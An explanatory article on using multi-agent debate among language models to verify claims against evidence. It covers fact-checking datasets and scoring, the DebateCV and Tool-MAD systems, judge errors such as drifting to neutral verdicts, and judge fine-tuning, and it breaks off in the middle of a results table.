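# Multi-agent debate for checking claims against evidence: accuracy, conformity and irrelevant persuasion

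## Checking a claim against evidence, and where debate comes in

Multi-agent debate is a way of using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read each other's arguments and answer again, until they agree or a judge decides. It can be used for claim verification, also known as automated fact-checking, which means working out whether a body of evidence supports a factual statement.

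A claim-verification system takes in a claim and a set of evidence, usually passages from web pages. It returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted", and a justification, which is a short explanation of how the evidence leads to that verdict. The verdict is based only on the evidence provided, so a true claim gets "not enough evidence" if that evidence doesn't settle it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual design retrieve-then-verify. A search component picks the most relevant documents from a large collection, and a second component reads them and gives the verdict.

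The second step can fail even when the first has worked. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. A system called HerO, in which a single agent (one instance of a language model with its own prompt) reads the evidence, judged the claim false because one document put the urban share at 36% in 2008. The agent overlooked newer evidence for the 52% figure, which the search had also found. The hope behind debate is that a second agent would question a figure as old as the 36% one. But a second agent might also make the same mistake, or talk the first out of a correct answer.

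### How the datasets label claims

To count such mistakes, researchers need claims with known verdicts. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 of them. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, checked it against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages and labelled it supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the verdict. What counts as not enough information is partly a convention. Under the FEVER guidelines, for example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships.

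Invented claims are tidier than the ones journalists check, so *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own. Another broke the fact-checkers' reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages that predated the claim according to a search engine, and gave a verdict. A third gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and if they differed again, the team discarded the claim.

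AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which covers sources that disagree and claims that are true but misleading. He and colleagues give the example of "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. When a second set of annotators redid 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for the task, but it means that a careful person might also have given some of the "wrong" verdicts.

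Scores also depend on the mix of labels. Journalists mostly pick claims that look false, and in AVeriTeC's development split, on which many systems report their results, 61% of the 500 claims are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score 61%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 53.2% on the same split with no evidence.

VitaminC is the dataset closest to the Nigerian mistake. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, and had annotators write claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other does not. When an edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, a claim of more than 5 million sales went from refuted to supported. A classifier trained on FEVER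 changed its verdict on only 56% of such pairs, but on 86% after VitaminC examples were added to its training data. Those models were small by present standards and saw one version at a time, whereas HerO had both the old and the new figure and had to work out which one was "current".

SciFact and WiCE divide the task more finely. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims. Annotators trained in the life sciences or language processing wrote claims based on citation sentences from scientific articles, and an expert negated some of them. Each label applies to a claim paired with one abstract from a collection of 5,183, because judging the claim as a whole would require a systematic review. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares Wikipedia sentences with the articles they cite. A language model split each sentence into subclaims,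 three on average, and people labelled each subclaim supported, partially supported or not supported, with no "refuted" label. A sentence is supported if every subclaim is supported, not supported if no subclaim is even partially supported, and partially supported otherwise. In the development set, 54.7% of sentences are partially supported.

Datasets can label the same situation differently, so an accuracy figure means little without the name of the dataset. If the evidence confirms half of a claim and doesn't address the other half, the claim is partially supported in WiCE but lacks enough evidence under AVeriTeC's definitions. If two studies disagree about a claim, SciFact gives each study its own label, while AVeriTeC gives the claim a single label of "conflicting evidence".

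### Annotated evidence, retrieved evidence and the AVeriTeC score

A test can give the system either annotated evidence, the passages that human annotators chose as the right basis for the verdict (many papers call it "gold" evidence), or retrieved evidence, which is whatever a search found. He and colleagues ran GPT-4o as a single agent on AVeriTeC's development split with each kind. It was right on 81.6% of claims with annotated evidence and 63.8% with evidence from HerO's search, not much above the 61% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". Usmanova and colleagues found a gap of 14 to 22 points across the models they tested. Bad evidence can even be worse than none. On a dataset of social-media posts about climate, with scientific abstracts as the evidence, adding retrieved passages lowered the language models' accuracy.

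Annotated evidence also has gaps. In FEVER, Thorne and colleagues' dataset, ordinary annotators found about 72% of the evidence that experts with no time limit found. When the dataset was used for a competition, the organisers annotated any new evidence the entrants' systems found and added it to the test set (*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, 2018).

A system can also reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. Thorne and colleagues' own baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% if it also had to produce the right sentences. Exact matching of this kind works within Wikipedia. On the open web the same fact sits on many pages in different words, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues devised a looser test, the AVeriTeC score. The system submits up to ten question-and-answer pairs as its evidence. A measure of textual similarity called METEOR compares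 each one with each of the annotators' pairs, and an algorithm then matches them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

u = (1/|Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y) · X(ŷ, y)

Here Y is the set of annotated pairs, ŷ is a submitted pair and y an annotated one, f is their METEOR similarity, and X is 1 if the algorithm matched them and 0 otherwise. The verdict counts only if u reaches 0.25. Suppose there are three annotated pairs, and their matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Then u is 0.30, and a correct verdict scores a point. If the first match scored 0.2 instead, u would be 0.20, and the claim would score zero even if the verdict were correct.

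The cutoff is crude. When two groups of human annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their evidence matched at only 0.22 on average, often because they had reached the same verdict in different ways. One annotator asked where South Africa ranked in Africa for alcohol consumption, while another asked how many litres its people drank. The score also does not check answers against their sources, so a well-worded fabrication can pass. In He and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.8% but an AVeriTeC score of 47.8%. Their agents debate only after a search has fixed the evidence, which limits how much debate can improve this score, because a claim whose evidence scores below the cutoff gets zero regardless of the debate.

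### Where debate came from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins and which loses. The agents learn by playing against themselves, and once trained, they can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of the story, while the opponent needs only one weak point and can steer the exchange towards something small enough for the judge to check.

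Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect debaters would let a judge limited to fairly quick computations settle every problem in PSPACE, a much larger class. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The accuracy of a classifier that saw only six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

Results with text have been mixed, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes in its review. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not help judges answer questions about a story, but a 2023 experiment on questions from the same source found that it did. The later team attributed the difference to longer debates, a judge who could question the debaters, and a judge who could not read the story at all. This last difference should concern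 fact-checkers, because the judge in He and colleagues' system holds the same evidence as the debaters and so has much less to learn from them than Irving and colleagues' judge did.

Discussion among equals has a separate origin, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Du and colleagues gave one question to several copies of ChatGPT. Each answered alone, then read the others' answers and wrote a new one. This pass, called a round, could be repeated. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, against 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote, which takes the most common of several independent answers. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0% and a vote 81.0%, a difference within the margins of error. Debate also beat a single agent on tests of factual knowledge, scoring 71.1%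 against 63.9% on a set of exam questions. Du and colleagues reported no vote for these tests, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the discussion or just from asking three times. They also noted that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to better answers.

There was also a human model for fact-checking, at the American organisation PolitiFact. A reporter there researches a claim and suggests a rating, which a panel of editors known as the "star chamber" then reviews. Accounts differ on how the panel decides. PolitiFact staff once told readers that a majority of three editors decides, while the organisation's published principles say only that a panel of at least three determines the ruling. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Half True Happens*, whose writer watched three editors argue over a proposed "Half True", says that all three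 must agree. He et al., who know of the sessions from Graves's *Deciding What's True* (2013), present their system as a star chamber of language models. The comparison is loose, since PolitiFact's editors are different people with no assigned side to defend.

### Three arrangements

Because its roots are so different, the word "debate" has no settled meaning. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that some definitions require a common answer, some do not, and some require a judge. They defined debate as two or more agents that discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes one agent criticising its own work. For checking claims, three arrangements need separate names.

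In some systems, such as DebateCV (He and colleagues), two debaters argue assigned sides before a judge. On the Nigerian claim, one would have to argue for 52% and the other against it, whatever each debater's initial assessment. Its role would favor finding the newer figure for the first debater and emphasizing the old one for the second, so the verdict would depend on the judge.

In a discussion among equals, no agent is assigned a side. Each agent forms a verdict, reads the others' verdicts and may revise its own, as in Du and colleagues' procedure. If one of three agents notices the date on the 36% figure, it can tell the other two, but it may also drop the point because it is outnumbered.

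When agents answer independently and then vote, they don't discuss the claim, so the agent that noticed the date is outvoted two to one. A vote helps when agents make different mistakes. If three agents were each right 63.8% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least two of them would be right on about 70% of claims. He and colleagues had three GPT-4o agents vote using the same retrieved evidence, and accuracy was 64.4%. Copies of one model reading the same documents evidently tend to fail on the same claims.

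### Switches that cancel out

Comparing accuracy before and after a discussion can hide most of what happened in it. In an invented example, one agent gives a verdict on each of ten claims before and after reading its peers' messages.

| Claim | Correct verdict | Before | After | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | Supported | Supported | None |
| 2 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | None |
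| 3 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | None |
| 4 | Supported | Supported | Refuted | Harmful |
| 5 | Refuted | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Harmful |
| 6 | Supported | Refuted | Supported | Corrective |
| 7 | Not enough evidence | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Corrective |
| 8 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | None |
| 9 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | None |
| 10 | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Wrong to wrong |

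Accuracy is 70% both before and after, but half the verdicts changed. The agent switched two of its seven correct verdicts to wrong ones (harmful switches) and two of its three wrong verdicts to correct ones (corrective switches).

These shares matter more than the raw counts. If an agent starts with accuracy a, repairs a share c of its wrong verdicts and loses a share h of its correct ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ah. Discussion therefore raises accuracy only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). GPT-4o starts at 63.8% on retrieved evidence, so its repair rate has to be more than about 1.8 times its loss rate. On annotated evidence it starts at 81.6%, and the ratio has to be more than about 4.4. The same repair and loss rates could raise an agent's accuracy when the evidence is poor and lower it when the evidence is good.

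An agent may change its verdict without any influence from its peers, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and may answer differently when asked again. A re-ask baseline measures how often this happens by repeating the question without any message from a peer. Switches beyond that baseline can have two causes. An agent may drop "refuted" on the Nigerian claim because a peer pointed out that the 36% dates from 2008, or just because two peers said "supported". Only the second is conformity, and an experimenter has to control what the peers say to distinguish it from persuasion by evidence.

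## Two opposing debaters and a judge

DebateCV, which He and colleagues modelled on PolitiFact's star chamber, has two debaters with assigned sides and a judge. In the main experiments, both debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and the judge ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Without special training, the judge got fewer claims right than a single Llama agent that read the evidence but saw no debate. After training on simulated debates, the judge did slightly better than a single agent that had also been trained.

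### How a debate runs

All three agents receive the claim and the same evidence. The affirmative debater speaks first. It is prompted to break the claim into parts, argue that the claim is true, and cite each piece of evidence with its web address. The negative debater reads this argument and replies that the claim is false. It can present counter-evidence, offer another explanation or question whether its opponent's evidence is sufficient, but it always argues for the verdict "refuted". Neither debater therefore argues for "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", which are two of AVeriTeC's four verdicts.

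The judge then fills in a form in which it summarises what the round added, notes what is missing from either side's case, and decides whether to continue. If a verdict is clear or the debaters are only repeating themselves, it should stop, pick one of the four verdicts and justify it. Otherwise it explains why another round is needed, and the affirmative debater receives its opponent's argument with the question "Do you agree with this perspective?" This question is odd because the debater's side is fixed. If three rounds pass without a verdict, the judge receives a final prompt to sum up the whole debate and choose one.

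The negative debater always has the last word. A judge that tended to favour the last speaker would probably score higher on AVeriTeC, because most of the claims in that dataset are false. Reversing the speaking order would test for this bias.

### The New Zealand claim

He and colleagues give the example of a claim that New Zealand's Abortion Act doesn't require anyone to give medical support to a baby that survives an abortion. AVeriTeC's label is "refuted". A single agent judged the claim supported, because several documents reported that Parliament had rejected an amendment that would have created such a duty. Three agents deciding by vote made the same mistake, although one had noticed a provision that seemed to require medical support.

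In the debate, the affirmative debater relied on the rejected amendment too. The negative debater replied that the Act itself clearly sets out "a duty to provide medical care", and that Parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant. The judge decided that the wording of the Act was the stronger evidence and ruled the claim refuted. He et al. present this as a case where debate brought out direct evidence that the other methods had undervalued.

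But the Act contains no such wording. The nearest provision in the Parliament of New Zealand's *Abortion Legislation Act 2020* is in section 14, which lets health workers decline to take part in abortions on grounds of conscience but does not override their duty to give prompt and appropriate medical assistance to any person in a medical emergency. The debater's quotation, which He and colleagues shortened for publication, is much closer to the amendment that failed. That amendment lost by 37 votes to 80, according to Right To Life UK's *NZ PM Jacinda Ardern votes against amendment requiring medical help for babies*, a campaign group's account of the vote. It would have given a health practitioner present at the birth "a duty to provide the child with appropriate medical care". The debater seems to have mistaken the rejected amendment for the law.

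The label is also debatable. In *NZ does not have the world's most extreme abortion laws*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Shteyman (2022) examined a video that made a similar claim. Shteyman rated as false the claim that the legislation had removed a requirement to give these babies medical support. But Mark Henaghan, the law professor Shteyman interviewed, said the legislation had never specified this requirement because doctors already had an implied ethical duty. If he is right, the claim about what the Act mandates is literally true but may mislead people about what doctors would do, so a verdict of "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" would have been defensible.

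DebateCV thus got credit for the expected verdict even though its reasoning relied on a quotation that isn't in the Act. The judge had the evidence and could have looked for the passage, but it was prompted to assess whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the prompt doesn't mention checking quotations. Another debate system, Tribunal, does check them. In this case, the check might have to establish that the words came from the Act, not just that they appear somewhere in the evidence, since a news story about the failed amendment could easily contain them.

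### An untrained judge does worse than no debate

He et al. tested DebateCV on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development split, using annotated evidence and evidence from two search systems. In the results below, the retrieved evidence comes from HerO's search system.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe that search in *HerO at AVeriTeC*. A language model writes eight imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim. These may well be wrong, but they contain the kind of wording a relevant document would use. A keyword search with the claim and the articles picks 10,000 sentences from AVeriTeC's store of web pages, and a second model narrows these to ten by comparing their meaning with that of the claim and the articles. Another model writes a question for each sentence to answer, and these question-and-answer pairs are the evidence.

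With annotated evidence, a single untrained Llama-3.1-8B agent was right on 76.8% of claims, but the same model was right on only 66.6% when it judged a debate. With retrieved evidence, the figures were 62.4% and 53.8%. Reading the debate therefore led the judge to get 51 fewer claims right out of 500 in the first case and 43 fewer in the second, even though the arguments came from a generally stronger model. With retrieved evidence, the judge was also less accurate than always answering "refuted", which would be right on 61% of claims.

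An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported the opposite result, with debate ahead of the single agent. The untrained debate scored 68.6% on annotated evidence and 53.4% on retrieved evidence, close to the later figures, but the single Llama agent scored only 61.4% and 45.6%. In the later version, the single agent's accuracy was more than 15 points higher with each kind of evidence, which put it ahead of debate. Other reports that debate beats a single agent may depend just as heavily on how well the researchers set up the single agent.

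### The drift to neutral verdicts

Many of the judge's errors involved the two verdicts that neither debater argues for. He and colleagues measured how often the judge wrongly gave "not enough evidence" to claims with another correct label. The untrained judge's false positive rate was 25.0%, or about 116 of the 465 such claims in the development split. The judge made 231 errors on retrieved evidence and 167 on annotated evidence, so this mistake accounts for roughly half of its errors or more.

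In the 2025 version, debate worsened an existing tendency to wrongly label claims "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". On retrieved evidence, the single Llama agent had false positive rates of 4.5% and 12.6% for these labels. With debate, the rates rose to 9.4% and 26.2%.

Assigned sides could have this effect because each debater has to argue its side even when the evidence is against it. One true claim in the test is that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The negative debater argued that "confirmed" could refer to the day she took up her duties, October 27. Against another true claim, that the New York Post had endorsed Donald Trump for re-election, it argued that the endorsement came with criticisms and so was not clear-cut. The affirmative debater had to defend the false claim that Bill Gates had helped to plan the COVID-19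 pandemic, so it argued that his early warnings suggested foreknowledge. The judge got all three of these right, but a weaker judge, or the same judge on a harder claim, could easily take the two opposing arguments as a sign that the evidence was divided.

The judge has to be able to reject both sides, because sometimes a neutral verdict is correct. One example is a claim that Daniel Andrews, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. The affirmative debater pointed to Chinese ownership of water rights, and the negative debater said that this didn't prove any sale had been approved. The judge noted that both were relying on inference and had no concrete evidence about a transaction. It chose "not enough evidence", which was the correct label.

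Errors were also more common in longer debates. He and colleagues counted the correct and incorrect verdicts by the number of rounds before the judge stopped, using retrieved evidence:

| Rounds | Untrained judge: claims | Correct | Trained judge: claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 | 69% | 330 | 79% |
| 2 | 125 | 38% | 151 | 62% |
| 3 | 98 | 31% | 19 | 58% |

This doesn't show that extra rounds cause errors, because the judge asks for another round when it finds no clear verdict, so the later rows contain more of the hard claims. He et al. acknowledge this and add that language models tend to get worse over long conversations. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to fix the number of rounds in advance or ask the judge for a provisional verdict after each one. Still, the extra rounds evidently weren't enough for the untrained judge, which was right on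 less than a third of the 98 claims that went to a third round.

### Is it conformity?

He and colleagues suggest that the drift may be a "conformity bias", in which the judge leans towards agreeing with both debaters to avoid contradicting either. The name doesn't fit well. Nobody gives the neutral answer before the judge does, so the judge has no majority to join. It also has no earlier verdict to abandon, because it doesn't commit to one before the debate. "Compromise" would describe the behaviour better, without implying that social pressure causes it.

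The judge may instead be treating the debaters' disagreement as a sign that the evidence conflicts. If two people sincerely disagree after reading the same documents, that is some reason to think the documents are unclear. But DebateCV's debaters are prompted to disagree however clear the evidence is, so a judge that overlooks this will see conflict in the evidence even when there is none.

The form the judge fills in after every round could also be responsible, because it has a required field called "Evidence Gaps" and there is nearly always something to put in it. The prompt also reserves "supported" for claims that the evidence fully supports, so a quibble about the word "confirmed" might be enough to rule that verdict out.

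Simple experiments could help distinguish these causes. If the judge is misreading the disagreement, a prompt stressing that the debaters were assigned their sides should make neutral verdicts less common. If the form is the problem, removing the field about gaps should do the same. If the judge gives just as many neutral verdicts when it reads the two arguments as a list of points for and against, with no mention of debaters, a reluctance to contradict other agents can't be the explanation.

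### Training the judge

He and colleagues propose a remedy called Debate-SFT, which trains only the judge. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the answers in a set of examples. Each example here must contain a debate, the correct verdict and a justification for that verdict. No public collection of debates between human fact-checkers existed, so He and colleagues generated their own, called SynDeC.

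He and colleagues ran the untrained system on all 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training split, with the annotated evidence. The judge's verdict was wrong on 936 of them, or 31%. For each of these, a corrector agent received the debate and the correct verdict, and wrote a justification that led from the debate to that verdict. They then fine-tuned the judge on the debates, training it to produce the correct verdict and a justification. The justification was the corrector's where the judge had been wrong, and the judge's own otherwise.

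The corrector's job is questionable because it is given the correct verdict before it starts. If the debaters missed the decisive evidence, it still has to explain how the debate leads to that verdict. He and colleagues argue that the human annotations keep these justifications factually grounded. The annotations do ground the verdict and the evidence, but they don't guarantee that the reasoning connecting the two is sound. A judge trained on such examples could learn to reach the right label and then rationalise it.

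The corrected examples nevertheless seem to have helped. The 2025 version trained the judge in two steps. The first used only the claims the judge had got right, and brought its accuracy to 81.2% on annotated evidence and 67.2% on retrieved evidence. The second used the claims the judge had got wrong, training it to prefer the corrected answer to its own, and raised accuracy to 83.4% and 72.0%. Without the second step, debate would have been less accurate than the fine-tuned single agent on retrieved evidence.

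After Debate-SFT, the false positive rate for "not enough evidence" fell from 25.0% to 0.4%, or from about 116 claims to two. The judge also settled more debates in one round and sent only 19 claims to a third. It may have improved partly by reading the arguments better and partly by learning which labels are common in AVeriTeC. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that 9.2% of claims in the training split are labelled "not enough evidence" and 6.4% "conflicting evidence". In the development split, the shares are 7.0% and 7.6%. A judge that never gave either verdict would have a false positive rate of zero for both and could still label up to 85.4% of development claims correctly. To tell whether the trained judge had become more discerning or had just stopped giving neutral verdicts, we would also need to know how many of the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence it recognised.

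A test in the 2025 version supports the less flattering explanation. He and colleagues ran the system with no evidence, and the untrained judge matched the label on 46.0% of claims and the trained one on 65.0%, a gain of 19 points. With retrieved evidence, the gain from training was 18.6 points. Since training helped about as much without evidence, much of the improvement can't have come from weighing evidence better. A judge with no evidence should answer "not enough evidence" every time, which would score 7%. The trained judge scored far higher because it was giving definite verdicts based on the debaters' unsupported arguments, its own background knowledge or the usual mix of labels. The final version trained the judge somewhat differently, so the exact figures may not carry over.

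### Comparison with a trained single agent

Measuring what debate itself contributes requires comparing the trained judge with a trained system that doesn't use debate. He and colleagues used a version of HerO that runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the same model as their judge. Yoon and colleagues had fine-tuned it to read the claim and the evidence, write a justification and then give a verdict.

| System | Annotated evidence | Retrieved evidence |
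|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 76.8% | 62.4% |
| Debate, untrained judge | 66.6% | 53.8% |
| One agent, fine-tuned (HerO) | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, trained judge | 83.4% | 72.8% |

The trained debate beats HerO by 3.0 points on annotated evidence and 2.6 on retrieved evidence, or 15 and 13 claims out of 500. Fine-tuning makes a much larger difference than debate. On retrieved evidence, fine-tuning adds 7.8 points to the single agent and 19 to the judge, although more than 8 of those 19 only recover what the untrained judge lost by reading the debate.

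DebateCV's small advantage over HerO doesn't depend on using a stronger model for the debaters. HerO's verdicts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone, whereas DebateCV's judge also had arguments from GPT-4o-mini, and those might have included details from the evidence that Llama would leave out. He and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing the debaters' model. With Llama debaters, accuracy on retrieved evidence was 72.6%, almost the same as the 72.8% with GPT-4o-mini, and it was at least 71.8% with every model they tried.

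It may still depend on extra computation. HerO gives its verdict in one call to a model, while each round of DebateCV takes three, one for each debater and one for the judge. At the number of rounds the trained judge used, that averages just over four calls per claim. A debate used about 7,040 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,820 of output per claim. In the 2025 version, a single untrained agent used about 810 tokens of input and 420 of output. The run with Llama debaters made the same kinds of calls, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. A fairer test would give HerO four attempts at each claim and take a vote, or have it write a case for each side before deciding.

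The training material differed too. HerO was trained on justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators, and its own justifications can be very short. One example from Yoon and colleagues reads, in full, "No former experience stated." DebateCV's judge was trained on justifications that a language model had written about a whole debate. A single agent fine-tuned on equally detailed justifications might close some of the gap without any debaters.

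The extra computation costs little. At the $0.0022 per claim that He and colleagues report for a debate, the 74 fact-checks that PolitiFact published in the third quarter of 2024 would have cost about 16 cents. Producing the verdict can also be a small part of the running time. When Yoon and colleagues ran the full-size HerO on the development split, finding the evidence took six hours and producing the verdicts took 12 minutes.

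At these prices, a larger model is an alternative to debate. The full-size HerO, which uses a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B for its verdicts, scored 75.2% on the same claims with its own search, 2.4 points more than DebateCV with an 8B judge. Before fine-tuning, the 70B model scored only 54.0% with ten examples in its prompt, so training alone added 21 points. InFact, which uses GPT-4o and gathers evidence its own way, scored 72.4% in *ClaimCheck*'s comparison, about level with DebateCV. All of these models date from 2024, and the gains from debate could be larger or smaller with the much stronger models of late 2026.

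Another reason to hold a debate is that a fact-checker needs an explanation readers can follow, as well as an accurate verdict. He and colleagues report that human experts rated DebateCV's justifications as substantially higher in quality. Such justifications could help an editor decide whether to trust a verdict. But the New Zealand justification was also clear and well organised, and a rater would have had to open the Act to find out that it relied on a misattributed quotation.

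Better evidence would help more than any of this. The trained judge scored 10.6 points higher with annotated evidence than with retrieved evidence, about four times its advantage over HerO. DebateCV's debaters can't narrow that gap because they can't search for evidence themselves, as debaters in other systems can.

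## Agents that search for evidence while they argue

A search that runs once, before a debate starts, can be based only on the wording of the claim, not on what the debaters later disagree about. On the New Zealand claim, they ultimately disagreed about what the Abortion Act says, and a debater that could open the Act would have found that the quoted duty isn't in it. But the debaters in He and colleagues' DebateCV couldn't look anything up, so arguing longer about the documents they had couldn't make up for a missing one that would have settled the question.

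*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets both debaters search again in every round. One searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other the live web. Neither has an assigned side, so the debate is a discussion among equals. A judge gives the verdict only if the two fail to agree.

### How Tool-MAD works

In the first round, each agent turns the claim into a search query, retrieves three documents with its own tool, and explains what they show. It ends its answer with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. From the second round on, each agent receives its opponent's last answer and its own last query. It keeps the query or writes a new one, retrieves three documents, and answers again.

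The debate ends early if the two verdicts match and both answers pass two quality checks. If this doesn't happen within three rounds, the judge reads the whole history, including the retrieved documents and each agent's average scores, and chooses a verdict.

Rewriting a query can correct a verdict, as it did for a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott. The early queries returned his runs batted in (RBIs) for single seasons, so the verdict was "not enough information". A later query for "total career RBIs" returned 1,860, and the system reached the correct verdict. A single agent could have rewritten the query too, but Tool-MAD assumes that an opponent's answer will often reveal what is missing.

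However, an agent sees its opponent's answer but not the documents behind it. The prompt for choosing a query also gives the goal as "to reach a consensus with an accurate answer". An agent that concedes must therefore trust its opponent's account of the evidence, unless its own next search happens to confirm it.

### The two quality checks

The first check, faithfulness, measures how much of an answer the retrieved documents support. A language model splits the answer into factual statements s₁, s₂ and so on, and decides for each one whether it follows from the documents D:

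F = (1/|S|) × Σ v(sᵢ, D)

Here |S| is the number of statements, and v is 1 if the documents support the statement and 0 otherwise.

The second check, answer relevance, measures whether the answer addresses the claim. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. A program converts the claim q and each question qᵢ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and averages their similarity:

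AR = (1/n) × Σ cos(e(q), e(qᵢ))

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. An answer passes if F is at least 0.7 and AR is at least 0.8.

Suppose an agent checking the claim about Nigeria's urban population makes four statements: a recent document puts the urban share at 52%, another document puts it at 36%, the 36% figure dates from 2008, and the share has risen every year since. If the documents support all but the last, F is 0.75. If the three questions written from the answer have similarities of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.74 to the claim, AR is their mean, 0.85, and the answer passes both checks. If the documents hadn't given a date for the 36% figure, F would be 0.5 and the debate would continue, even if the opponent agreed with the verdict.

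Neither check measures the quality of the documents. An agent that found only the 2008 document and answered "refuted, because the share is 36%" would score perfectly on faithfulness and probably high on relevance. Still, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones on both measures in all four of Jeong and colleagues' datasets, so the scores are somewhat useful to a judge.

The thresholds are a compromise between strictness and debate length. Most relevance scores were above 0.8, but many faithfulness scores fell between 0.7 and 0.8, so a stricter faithfulness cutoff would have prolonged many debates. The paper's description applies the thresholds to each round, but its published algorithm adds up an agent's scores over the rounds and compares the total with the thresholds. If the program does the same, two rounds with a faithfulness score of 0.4 would be enough to pass.

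### Results on four datasets

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 random claims from each of four datasets. FEVEROUS has Wikipedia claims whose evidence can include tables, and FAVIQ has claims derived from information-seeking questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one agent, no search | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |
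| GPT-4o-mini, one agent, Wikipedia search | 62.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, debate, no search (MAD) | 71.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, debate, search beforehand (MADKE) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one agent, no search | 69.5 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one agent, Wikipedia search | 73.5 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
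| Llama-3.3-70B, debate, search beforehand (MADKE) | 62.5 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Tool-MAD | 74.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 66.5 |

Tool-MAD scores highest in every column for both models. With GPT-4o-mini, it leads MADKE, which searches once before the debate, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, or 2 to 11 claims out of 200. The 95% confidence interval for Tool-MAD's AVeriTeC score runs from 56% to 69%, which includes MADKE's 58.5%.

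The AVeriTeC scores are less impressive given that always answering "refuted" scores 61% on the development split. Tool-MAD's prompts also leave out AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", so it can't give that verdict.

The single agent with Wikipedia search is a suspiciously weak baseline. It uses ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. With GPT-4o-mini, searching lowered its accuracy on FEVEROUS from 37.0% to 24.0%, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. But when they gave two debaters the same kind of Wikipedia search, the pair scored 60.5%. Discussion is unlikely to explain a gain that large, because two debaters without tools scored 40.0%, only 3 points more than one agent without tools. The single agent probably handled its searches badly. On FEVER, where the single agent running Llama used its searches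 well, Tool-MAD got only one more claim right than it did.

### Which part of Tool-MAD helps

Jeong and colleagues also varied the tools while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
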